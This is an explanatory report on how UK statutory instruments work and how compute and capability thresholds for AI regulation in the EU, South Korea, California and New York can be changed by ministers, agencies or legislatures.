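# Changing AI thresholds by regulation instead of a new Act: what UK statutory instruments show about speed and parliamentary control

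## How can a UK minister change the law without a new Act?

British ministers usually make law through a statutory instrument (SI). Parliament passes an Act that gives a minister power to decide or change specified matters, and the minister uses that power by signing a document that has legal force. Most SIs have "Regulations" or "Order" in the title. Ministers use them for subjects as varied as merchant shipping, school standards and income tax.

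Changing the law by SI matters for artificial intelligence because some AI rules apply only above a technical threshold, and these thresholds go out of date quickly. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and a capability threshold on what the model can do in tests. If an Act sets a threshold but does not allow it to be changed by SI, Parliament has to pass another Act to change it. The UK has no general AI Act, so most of the evidence about how such powers work comes from online safety, cyber security, export control, investment screening and drugs law, where ministers already use SIs to set technical lists and limits.

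### Acts and statutory instruments

An Act begins as a bill. Members of the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords debate it in several stages and can amend any part of it. Both Houses normally have to agree on the same text before the monarch gives Royal Assent. For a statutory instrument (SI), officials in a government department draft the text and the minister signs it (the technical word is "makes"). Parliament's role, if the Act granting the power gives it one, is to approve or object. Lawyers call Acts primary legislation and SIs secondary, subordinate or delegated legislation.

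The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, explains in its guide *Delegated Legislation* that Parliament has neither the time nor the capacity to legislate at the scale, pace and level of detail that modern government needs. Parliament therefore sets the framework of policy in Acts and leaves much of the detail to ministers, so delegated legislation makes up most of the UK's general public law. The House of Lords Constitution Committee reported in *The Legislative Process* (2018) that there were an average of 3,000 to 3,500 SIs a year from the early 1990s to 2015, of which about 1,200 a year went through some form of parliamentary scrutiny. The total fell to a little over 1,200 in both 2016 and 2017.

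An Act can give a minister the power to make orders, rules or regulations. Under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, if that power is "exercisable by statutory instrument", the document the minister uses to exercise it is a statutory instrument (SI). The King's printer numbers and publishes each SI, so lawyers cite SIs by year and number. For example, S.I. 2025/439 is a set of company law regulations.

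### What the parent Act fixes in advance

Ministers can make law by SI only under a specific power, almost always granted by an Act, which is known as the SI's parent Act. The parent Act specifies who may use the power and what it covers. It also sets how Parliament will scrutinise the resulting SIs, and it may add conditions, such as a duty to consult first. A minister who goes beyond these terms risks losing in court, because judges can review SIs in ways they cannot review Acts.

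A delegated power, meaning any such power to make law on a stated matter, can be used repeatedly and passes to every later government unless Parliament repeals it or gives it an end date. Matthew England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, found that ministers and other bodies had used powers in 221 different Acts in the six months to May 2024, the oldest of them passed in 1939. The minister who changes a threshold may well belong to a different party from the minister who first proposed it.

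The government proposes a procedure for each power in its bill, and Parliament can change it while the bill is going through. No single rule determines the choice, but Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard manual of parliamentary practice, lists three tests of a power's significance that a joint committee of both Houses drew up in 1973: whether it substantially affects the provisions of an Act, whether it allows ministers to impose or increase taxes, and whether it has some other special importance, such as creating serious criminal offences. More significant powers ought to receive closer scrutiny. A power to change the number that determines which AI developers owe legal duties would arguably meet the first test, although the tests are presumptions and do not bind anyone.

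A framework bill, or skeleton bill, leaves most of its policy to later SIs. The Hansard Society describes such bills as containing "powers rather than policy". A framework bill on AI might require developers of "regulated models" to meet "safety requirements" and leave ministers to define both phrases. That would delegate far more than a bill that spells out the duties, names the threshold and lets a minister adjust the threshold later.

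### Henry VIII powers: an invented example

Suppose an Act contained these two lines:

> (1) This Act applies to any AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations.
>
> (2) The Secretary of State may by regulations amend this number.

10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation here, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer on decimal numbers. FLOPs are the usual unit for counting training compute. "Secretary of State" is the title of most ministers who head a department.

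Line (2) is a Henry VIII power, meaning a delegated power that lets a minister amend or repeal an Act by SI. The name refers to a 1539 Act that gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of law. To use the power, the minister would sign a short set of regulations with one operative sentence, something like "In section 1(1), for 10^26 substitute 10^27". Once the regulations took effect, the Act itself would read 10^27. Without line (2), the same edit would need a bill to pass through every stage in Parliament.

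The wording also limits the minister to raising or lowering a number. Replacing the count of operations with a score on a safety test, adding a new duty for developers, or exempting a favoured company would need a wider power or a new Act. In practice the drafter would add a third line stating that the regulations take the form of an SI and naming the procedure, because without that line Parliament might have no say over the new number.

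Much the same result is possible without a Henry VIII power. Line (1) could apply the Act to any model whose training used "more than the number of operations specified in regulations". The minister would set the number in an SI and could change it by making another, without amending the Act. The effect on developers would be the same, but MPs and peers would pass the Act without settling a figure, and there would be no threshold until the minister made the first regulations.

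The label "Henry VIII power" is therefore a poor guide to how much a power matters, which depends on what the minister can do with it. The Hansard Society points out that ministers need a Henry VIII power even to update the name of an organisation in an Act, while some powers that don't change the text of Acts have large effects on people's lives.

### Which committees look at what

Four kinds of committee appear in the procedures, and they do separate jobs.

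The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reports on whether bills delegate power inappropriately or provide too little scrutiny of it. The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy of SIs once ministers have laid them and decides whether to draw the House's special attention to any of them (see the terms of reference in its *Sixth Report*). The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks whether an SI is within the minister's powers and properly drafted, but does not judge its policy (*Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, 2026). Most Commons debates on SIs take place in Delegated Legislation Committees, which the House sets up anew for particular SIs.

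### The procedures and how often ministers use them

The procedures differ in whether the minister signs the instrument before or after Parliament has considered it, and in what happens if Parliament does nothing. The counts below are Matthew England's and cover SIs laid before Parliament between November 2023 and early May 2024.

| Procedure | When the minister signs | If neither House votes | SIs laid |
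|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Before laying the SI | The SI stays law | 291 |
| Draft negative | After a 40-day wait | The minister may sign | 12 |
| Draft affirmative | After Parliament approves | The SI never becomes law | 136 |
| Made affirmative | Before Parliament approves | The SI lapses | 7 |
| Super-affirmative | After extra scrutiny and approval | The SI never becomes law | 5 (all strengthened forms) |

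Another 7 of the 459 SIs only had to be laid, with no vote possible. About 63% of SIs took the made negative route and about 30% the draft affirmative. (These percentages use a count of 291 made negative SIs. One chart on the same dashboard shows 270, but that leaves the counts 22 short of the stated total, while 291 leaves them only one short.) Other sources give slightly different shares. The Hansard Society puts made negative SIs at around two-thirds in a normal period and draft affirmative ones at 20–25%. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* splits the total roughly 75 to 25 between negative and affirmative, and UK Parliament's website puts about 80% under the negative procedure. The order is the same throughout: most SIs become law unless Parliament stops them, a sizeable minority need a vote, and the other routes are rare.

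All of these shares exclude the many SIs that have no parliamentary procedure, including most commencement orders, which ministers use to bring parts of an Act into force. A threshold in an Act can therefore have no legal force for years after the Act is passed.

### The negative procedure

The minister signs the SI, and the department then lays it before Parliament. In the Commons, this means delivering copies to an office of the House, and officials record the laying in the House's daily papers. By convention, the SI should not take effect until at least 21 days after it is laid. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 requires only that the government lay the SI before it takes effect. If it is essential that the SI take effect before it is laid, the government must notify the Speakers of both Houses and explain why. Matthew England counted 17 breaches of the 21-day convention among the 291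 made negative SIs. Two SIs took effect before the government laid them, and both concerned an Abu Dhabi-backed fund's proposed purchase of the Telegraph newspaper.

Either House can annul the SI within 40 days, counted from the day it is laid. An MP who objects tables a motion, which members call a "prayer" because it asks the monarch to annul the instrument. According to UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure*, the government may then find time for a debate, usually in a Delegated Legislation Committee and very rarely in the Commons chamber. After a committee debate, the government does not have to provide time for a vote of the whole House. Peers can get a debate more easily because the government has less control over the Lords timetable. If nobody objects, the SI remains law without further action.

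If either House votes to annul the SI, nobody may take further steps under it after the date of the vote, and the King may revoke it by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice. Anything already done under the SI stays valid, and the minister can make a new one. After the 40 days, an MP can still table a motion to revoke the SI. If the House agrees, the motion blocks further steps under the SI but does not by itself revoke it.

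The 21 days are calendar days, but the 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved before an election or prorogued between sessions, and any break of more than four days that both Houses take at the same time. An SI laid just before the summer recess can therefore come into force in August, in line with the 21-day convention, with almost all of the 40 days still to run in the autumn.

In the rarer draft negative procedure, the minister lays the SI unsigned and must wait the 40 days before signing it. If either House votes against it in that time, the minister cannot sign it.

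### The draft affirmative procedure

Under the draft affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft statutory instrument before Parliament. It has no legal effect until both Houses approve it, or the Commons alone for most financial matters. If Parliament does not vote on the draft, it does not become law.

Before a minister lays a draft before Parliament, departments routinely send it to the lawyers of the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, who can point out defects while the text is still easy to change. Once the draft is laid, the joint committee examines it formally, and in the Lords a minister normally cannot move the motion to approve it until the committee has reported. In the Commons, most drafts go to a Delegated Legislation Committee of 16 to 18 MPs, who can debate for up to 90 minutes. The MPs usually agree only that they have "considered" the draft, and the whole House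 votes on approval on another day, without debate. Peers debate the draft in the chamber or in Grand Committee, a sitting in a separate room that any peer may attend. Their approval vote always takes place in the chamber. Once both Houses have approved the draft, the minister signs it.

The Hansard Society says this process usually takes four to six weeks. That includes only the parliamentary stage, not the months officials may have taken to draft the SI and consult on it.

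The Lords has more formal power over SIs than over bills. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons pass most bills over the Lords' objection after a delay, do not apply to SIs. If the Lords rejects a draft SI that the Commons has approved, the SI cannot take effect, according to UK Parliament's *Delegated legislation and other matters*, a chapter of the House of Lords' guide to its procedure. A government with a large Commons majority could in principle pass a new AI threshold in a bill despite the Lords' opposition, but fail to pass the same threshold in an SI.

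Some Acts require the affirmative procedure the first time a minister uses a power and the negative procedure every time after that. This suits numbers that ministers expect to change more than once. Under such an Act, Parliament would have to approve the first change to a compute threshold, and later changes would stand unless either House voted to reject them.

### The made affirmative procedure

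Ministers use the made affirmative procedure in urgent cases. The minister signs the SI, which usually takes effect at once, but it lapses unless both Houses approve it within a period set by the parent Act, generally 28 or 40 days excluding long parliamentary breaks. Parliament debates and votes on it in the same way as a draft SI. The Institute for Government gives the example of the coronavirus lockdown rules for England and Wales, which ministers made this way under a 1984 public health Act. In a less common form, the minister signs the SI first but it cannot take effect until Parliament approves it.

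A minister can use the made affirmative procedure only if the parent Act provides for it. If Parliament wanted ministers to be able to lower an AI threshold overnight after a dangerous discovery, it would have to write that power into the Act beforehand. If the Act offered only the draft affirmative procedure, the minister would have to wait for both Houses to vote.

### The super-affirmative procedure

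Super-affirmative procedures add a stage in which Parliament can comment while the text can still change. The details vary from Act to Act. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 has one of the best-known versions. It gives ministers a wide Henry VIII power, which lets them amend Acts to reduce regulatory burdens.

Under that Act the minister first consults on the proposal, then lays a draft order and an explanatory document recommending the negative, affirmative or super-affirmative procedure. Either House can insist on a stricter procedure within 30 days. Under the super-affirmative procedure, the draft lies before both Houses for 60 days. During that time either House may pass resolutions about it, a designated committee in each House may make recommendations, and anyone else may make representations. The minister must have regard to all of these and can then keep the original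 draft or lay a revised one, in either case with a statement about the representations. Both Houses then vote. Before the vote, either committee can recommend that the order go no further, which stops it unless the committee's own House rejects the recommendation in the same session.

If the closing votes take as long as they do for an ordinary draft affirmative SI, the parliamentary stage lasts about three months, in addition to the consultation. Other Acts arrange the steps differently. In a 2018 report, the Lords Constitution Committee cited a count by Hansard Society researchers of 16 variations in scrutiny procedure, 11 of them strengthened forms. The committee asked governments to reuse an existing model in future bills instead of inventing more.

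### Accept or reject

Neither House can normally amend an SI, whichever procedure applies. An MP who thinks a new compute threshold should be 10^27 instead of 10^28 could propose that change to a bill, but not to an SI. They can vote for or against the minister's number, or support a motion that records their regret but leaves the SI in force. Parliament has very rarely rejected an SI.

With a few unusual exceptions, only the minister can alter the text of an SI. One exception is the Census Act 1920, which allows Parliament to amend one kind of order. The Commons last considered such an amendment in 1975, as far as the UK Parliament report records. The minister can withdraw a draft affirmative SI at any time before signing it, revise it and lay it again. To change a negative SI, the minister can make another SI that revokes and replaces it.

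## Which AI thresholds are in law, why do they go out of date, and who may change them?

Four laws outside the UK place extra duties on AI developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations (FLOPs) in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and the president can change South Korea's. California and New York can change theirs only by passing a new law. No published text shows that any of the four thresholds has changed.

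### What a threshold stands in for

Lawmakers use these thresholds to pick out models that could do serious harm, because nobody can measure that potential directly. A compute threshold assumes that more training computation makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The first assumption has reasonable support. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score better on standard tests. A capability threshold, such as whether a model can give expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon, needs only the second assumption.

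A great practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second, multiplied by the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a company has 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The AI Act relies on developers having this information early. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to know before they finish a model that it will pass the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

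Capability thresholds are in law too, but legislators have mostly left the details to others. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The developer chooses these thresholds and can revise them, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies can therefore change the thresholds most closely tied to the actual danger without anyone's approval.

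### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold began in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The two thresholds applied until the Secretary did so. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

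The Commerce Department had by then used the 10^26 threshold a second time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Framework, an export control rule of January 2025, used it to identify "controlled models". In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw that rule as well. Because Congress had never voted on either measure, a new administration could drop both without asking Congress. The threshold remained in use because other lawmakers had copied it.

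### The European Union

The AI Act puts the most capable models in a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high impact capabilities. It defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal test changes as those models improve, even if the 10^25 figure stays the same.

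Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above 10^25 may try to rebut the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, after weighing the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. The criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, test results and the number of business users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model below 10^25 that may pose systemic risk.

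Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. A delegated act is the EU's nearest equivalent to a UK statutory instrument. It is law that the Commission makes under a power in an Act passed by the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models, and that the Commission could change its value or add more thresholds.

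Article 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (*Chapter XI*) sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. Once it adopts a delegated act, it must notify the Parliament and the Council at the same time. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The delegated act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council only by a qualified majority of governments.

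The EU procedure resembles the UK's draft negative procedure, but the wait is longer and an objection is harder to pass, since in the House of Commons it needs only a majority of those voting. Unlike most UK powers, the EU power has an expiry date. activeMind.legal's *Article 97* gives the term as five years from 1 August 2024, renewing automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time.

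The Commission has had this power for more than two years, but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. That text marks the changes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, made to other articles.

### South Korea

South Korea's Act applies safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute meets a standard that the president sets by decree, so the Act itself does not give the figure. This is the same design as a British Act that applies to models above "the number of operations specified in regulations". The State Council, the country's cabinet, deliberates on such decrees, but the National Assembly does not vote on them.

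South Korea's Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and developers waited about a year for the threshold figure. During 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT took the American figure into account, proposed 10^26 and consulted on it. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported in late December that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The ministry refused calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines. The Act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Operators above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect users (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

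Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft ministry notice, which ranks below the decree and combines the 10^26 figure with risk-based criteria for frontier systems. The ministry can therefore influence which systems are subject to duties without the president changing the decree or the Assembly changing the Act.

### California and New York

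California's lawmakers twice considered letting an agency change the threshold, but neither proposal became law. The first was in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update the bill's scope by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his veto message that concentrating on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

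The second was in SB 53, the narrower bill that replaced it. Early versions let the state's Attorney General use regulations to adjust the definition of a developer subject to the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for its members, lists the removal of that power among several changes that met opponents' concerns. In its place, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the Legislature. It must consider other jurisdictions' standards and hear from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It may recommend replacing compute with criteria based on capability. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that updates take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

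In New York the 10^26 figure is also in the statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The text of that version, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, lets the office make rules "to implement" the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It does not expressly let the office change the figure. A court might read "implement" broadly enough to allow this, but a power to carry out a definition is a weak basis for changing it. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law.

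### More models pass the threshold every year

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises because developers keep training larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the world's largest training run would be a tenth of the size of the largest run about 17 months later. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49% a year since 2023. If a run of 10^25 operations costs €50 million today and that trend continues, the same run will cost about €15 million in three years.

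Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it trained one model at the speed assumed earlier, it would pass 10^25 operations in under five hours and 10^26 in under two days. No company would use it quite like that, but the 116-day project in the earlier example now looks modest.

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds. It first estimated the size of each future year's largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that compute would be distributed across the year's other models as in past years, and counted how many passed each threshold. The central forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure was 10 under pessimistic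 assumptions about AI investment and 80 under optimistic ones. The researchers had lowered their spending assumptions after finding that they implied unreasonably high electricity demand in 2030.

Kumar and Manning separately forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% ranges), with each year adding more models than the year before. Under both forecasts, a regulator who starts with a handful of models will have dozens or hundreds within a few years unless someone changes the threshold.

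Checking the forecasts against what happened is harder. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models above 10^25, in a list that ends in mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26, and one of those, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was speculative. These counts give a baseline for the forecasts but don't yet test them, and the counts are themselves uncertain. Epoch AI rated nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers had disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that can demand records from developers would get much better estimates, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has found every relevant developer.

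There is some evidence that the growth of training runs has slowed, or at least become harder to see. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. In July 2026 the largest training run in the Epoch AI data was its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Fivefold yearly growth would have produced a run nearly ten times the size of Grok 3 by then. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size, or they may have used the computation for something else. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers have been spending heavily on experiments to improve their training methods, and that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI also expects the length of training runs to reach its economic limit, about nine months, around 2027, which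 could slow growth further. Slower growth would mean that fewer models pass the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds each year, but those already above them would stay there.

### Capable models can stay below it

The second kind of drift works in the opposite direction, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability, so that after an innovation a developer can reach the old level with less compute or a higher level with the same amount. If a model needed 10^26 operations when a law passed, an equally capable model may need only 10^25 a few years later, and the law will treat the two differently.

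Estimates of the speed vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several of the lower ones, including an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold progress a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depending on how the results for different capability levels are combined. The last column below converts each estimate into the time it would take for a capability that needed 10^26 operations to need only 10^25.

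| Estimate | Fall in training compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Half every 8 months | About 27 months |
| Amodei | Fourfold a year | About 20 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold a year | About 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold a year | About 7 months |

The MIRI figures are so much higher partly because they track the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far. That includes models from latecomers, who can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of earlier models. This is arguably the better measure for regulation, since a threshold has to cover the developer who can build something dangerous with the least compute. The estimate is fragile because it depends on uncertain compute figures and on one index of test scores, and the 60-fold version uses subjective weights.

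Developers can also use more computation after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so an operator can improve the results by letting the model run for longer. All four laws count only training computation towards their thresholds, although New York's fairly broad text includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. Reasoning models began to appear in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best scores on its combined capability index have risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models of the older type. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

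Distillation is a third way to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to the National Law Review, the definition in an earlier version of New York's law covered models made by distillation and added a second test, a compute cost of more than $100 million. The final text has neither. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act counts the compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning towards a model's total, but it does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

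### Tests wear out as well

A capability threshold would avoid these problems, since it would cover a capable model however its developer built it. But it would also go out of date, because the tests stop distinguishing between models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

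If a law had set a capability threshold at a time horizon of eight hours in March 2025, every public model would have been far below it. Twenty months later, the best model's time horizon would have been more than three times as long as the threshold, which might by then have covered ordinary commercial software. METR also needed new, harder tasks to measure models at this level, so a law that named the old set would have been tied to a test that METR itself had moved beyond.

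Some capabilities have no standard test. When Epoch AI looked for large image and video models, it found no standardised benchmarks for them, so it relied on user preferences and what it knew of each developer's resources.

Capabilities also spread quickly once one developer has them. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A government that notices a worrying ability in a closed model has about that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability, and no regulator can recall a downloaded model. The EU's ordinary objection period would take up about half of that time, and the Commission would also need months to draft its act and consult the national experts.

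### The argument over compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best tool for first selecting which models deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with risk, and regulators can measure it cheaply before a model exists and check it from outside. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude measure and did not think it should decide by itself which precautions a developer must take. They thought that should depend on closer evaluation of the selected models.

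Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that governments were relying on a link between compute and risk that they did not understand. She thought the link was uncertain and kept changing, because smaller models regularly outperform larger ones and developers improve finished models in ways that add little training compute. If governments used compute, she wanted them to set the threshold relative to the models of the day and combine it with other measures of risk.

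Later events have supported Hooker's view that the link is weak. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model with an estimated 3 to 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, yet at the end of 2024 V3 competed with models that had used several times more. Reasoning models and Grok 4's mediocre gains from a very large training run are further evidence. The objection that the thresholds covered almost no models is now weaker, because 33 models had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025.

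Kumar and Manning tested a relative threshold, under which the law would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plausibly handle that many, and nobody would need to amend the threshold. But older models would drop out of the law as the largest run grew, although they would be no less dangerous than before. A developer would also have to know the size of its rivals' training runs, which companies increasingly keep secret.

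After the veto of SB 1047, California asked a group of academics and policy experts to look at the question. Their June 2025 report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, concluded that no single threshold suits every purpose. It praised the EU's mixture of a default number, other criteria and expert alerts, and recommended that lawmakers provide ways to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether". The positions are closer than they look, because Heim and Koessler never wanted regulators to rely on compute alone. An arrangement like the EU's, where the number creates a presumption that evidence can overturn, is close to what they proposed. It seems a reasonable way to use a measure that is easy to calculate and available early but growing less reliable. A law that assigns duties by the number alone is much more exposed to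 Hooker's criticism.

### New numbers, new metrics and new duties

"Updating the threshold" can mean three changes. The first is a new number on the same measure, such as raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The second is a new metric, such as revenue, a test result or the number of users, which either replaces compute or is used alongside it. The third is new duties, which require more of the developers already above the threshold.

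| Law | New number | New metric | New duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, by delegated act | Commission can add benchmarks, amend the annex of criteria and designate single models | Parliament and Council; Commission can update documentation rules |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President, by decree | National Assembly; ministry notice can add risk criteria | National Assembly; ministry notice fills in details |
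| California's SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature, with yearly advice | New office can consider more reporting and publication |

Changing the number is the simplest amendment, but it fixes only one of the two ways a threshold goes out of date. Raising the threshold removes models that have become ordinary. It does nothing about dangerous models that needed little compute, and lowering the threshold to cover them would also cover a great many harmless models. When Epoch AI made its forecast in May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, compared with 33 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would have covered roughly ten times as many models in order to reach perhaps a few dangerous ones.

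Covering efficient models without covering everyone else therefore requires a new metric. Choosing one is a larger decision than changing a number, because it affects what evidence developers must produce as well as who is covered. It can also change the law's purpose. California's final version divides developers by revenue and puts the heavier duties on those above $500 million a year. Revenue is a fair guide to who can afford compliance, but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model might have only the lighter duties, or none if the model used less than 10^26 operations.

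New duties are the most contentious because each one raises costs for companies that are already covered. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement, and the Attorney General's power over the definition, to reduce opposition. New York's new office has no express power to change the threshold that decides who is covered, but it can consider requiring more information from companies above it, such as details after a safety incident or copies of their safety frameworks. The European Commission, by contrast, can change which models are classed as having systemic risk, but it needs the European Parliament and the Council to pass new legislation before it can add much to their providers' duties.

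## How fast have UK ministers changed technical rules by statutory instrument?

UK ministers have put one technical rule into force within about two weeks of receiving expert advice, but another set of changes was still not law in early December 2026 after nearly five years of work. Parliament caused little of this difference. Ministers moved quickly where they already had the power to make the change and the government had settled its policy, and more slowly where they consulted on definitions that businesses found unclear. The slowest changes needed a bill because ministers had lost the power to make them by statutory instrument.

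The four timelines below start when the government first published a proposal, or received the advice it acted on, and end when the rule took effect. Each is divided into policy work and consultation, time in Parliament, and the lead-in after Parliament has finished, when people can prepare for the rule. The start dates are partly a matter of judgement, since officials usually work on an idea for some time before it becomes public.

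### Export controls on quantum computers and AI chips

Companies need a licence to export goods on the UK's control lists. Many of the lists are in the Export Control Order 2008, an SI that ministers made under the Export Control Act 2002. Ministers amend the Order with further SIs under the negative procedure. In spring 2024, *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added quantum computers, advanced chips and some of the equipment for making them to the lists.

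The threshold for quantum computers combines the number of qubits with the C-NOT error. Qubits are the basic units in which a quantum computer holds information, and the C-NOT error measures how often a standard operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong.

| Working qubits | Needs a licence if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less |
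| 350–499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any figure |

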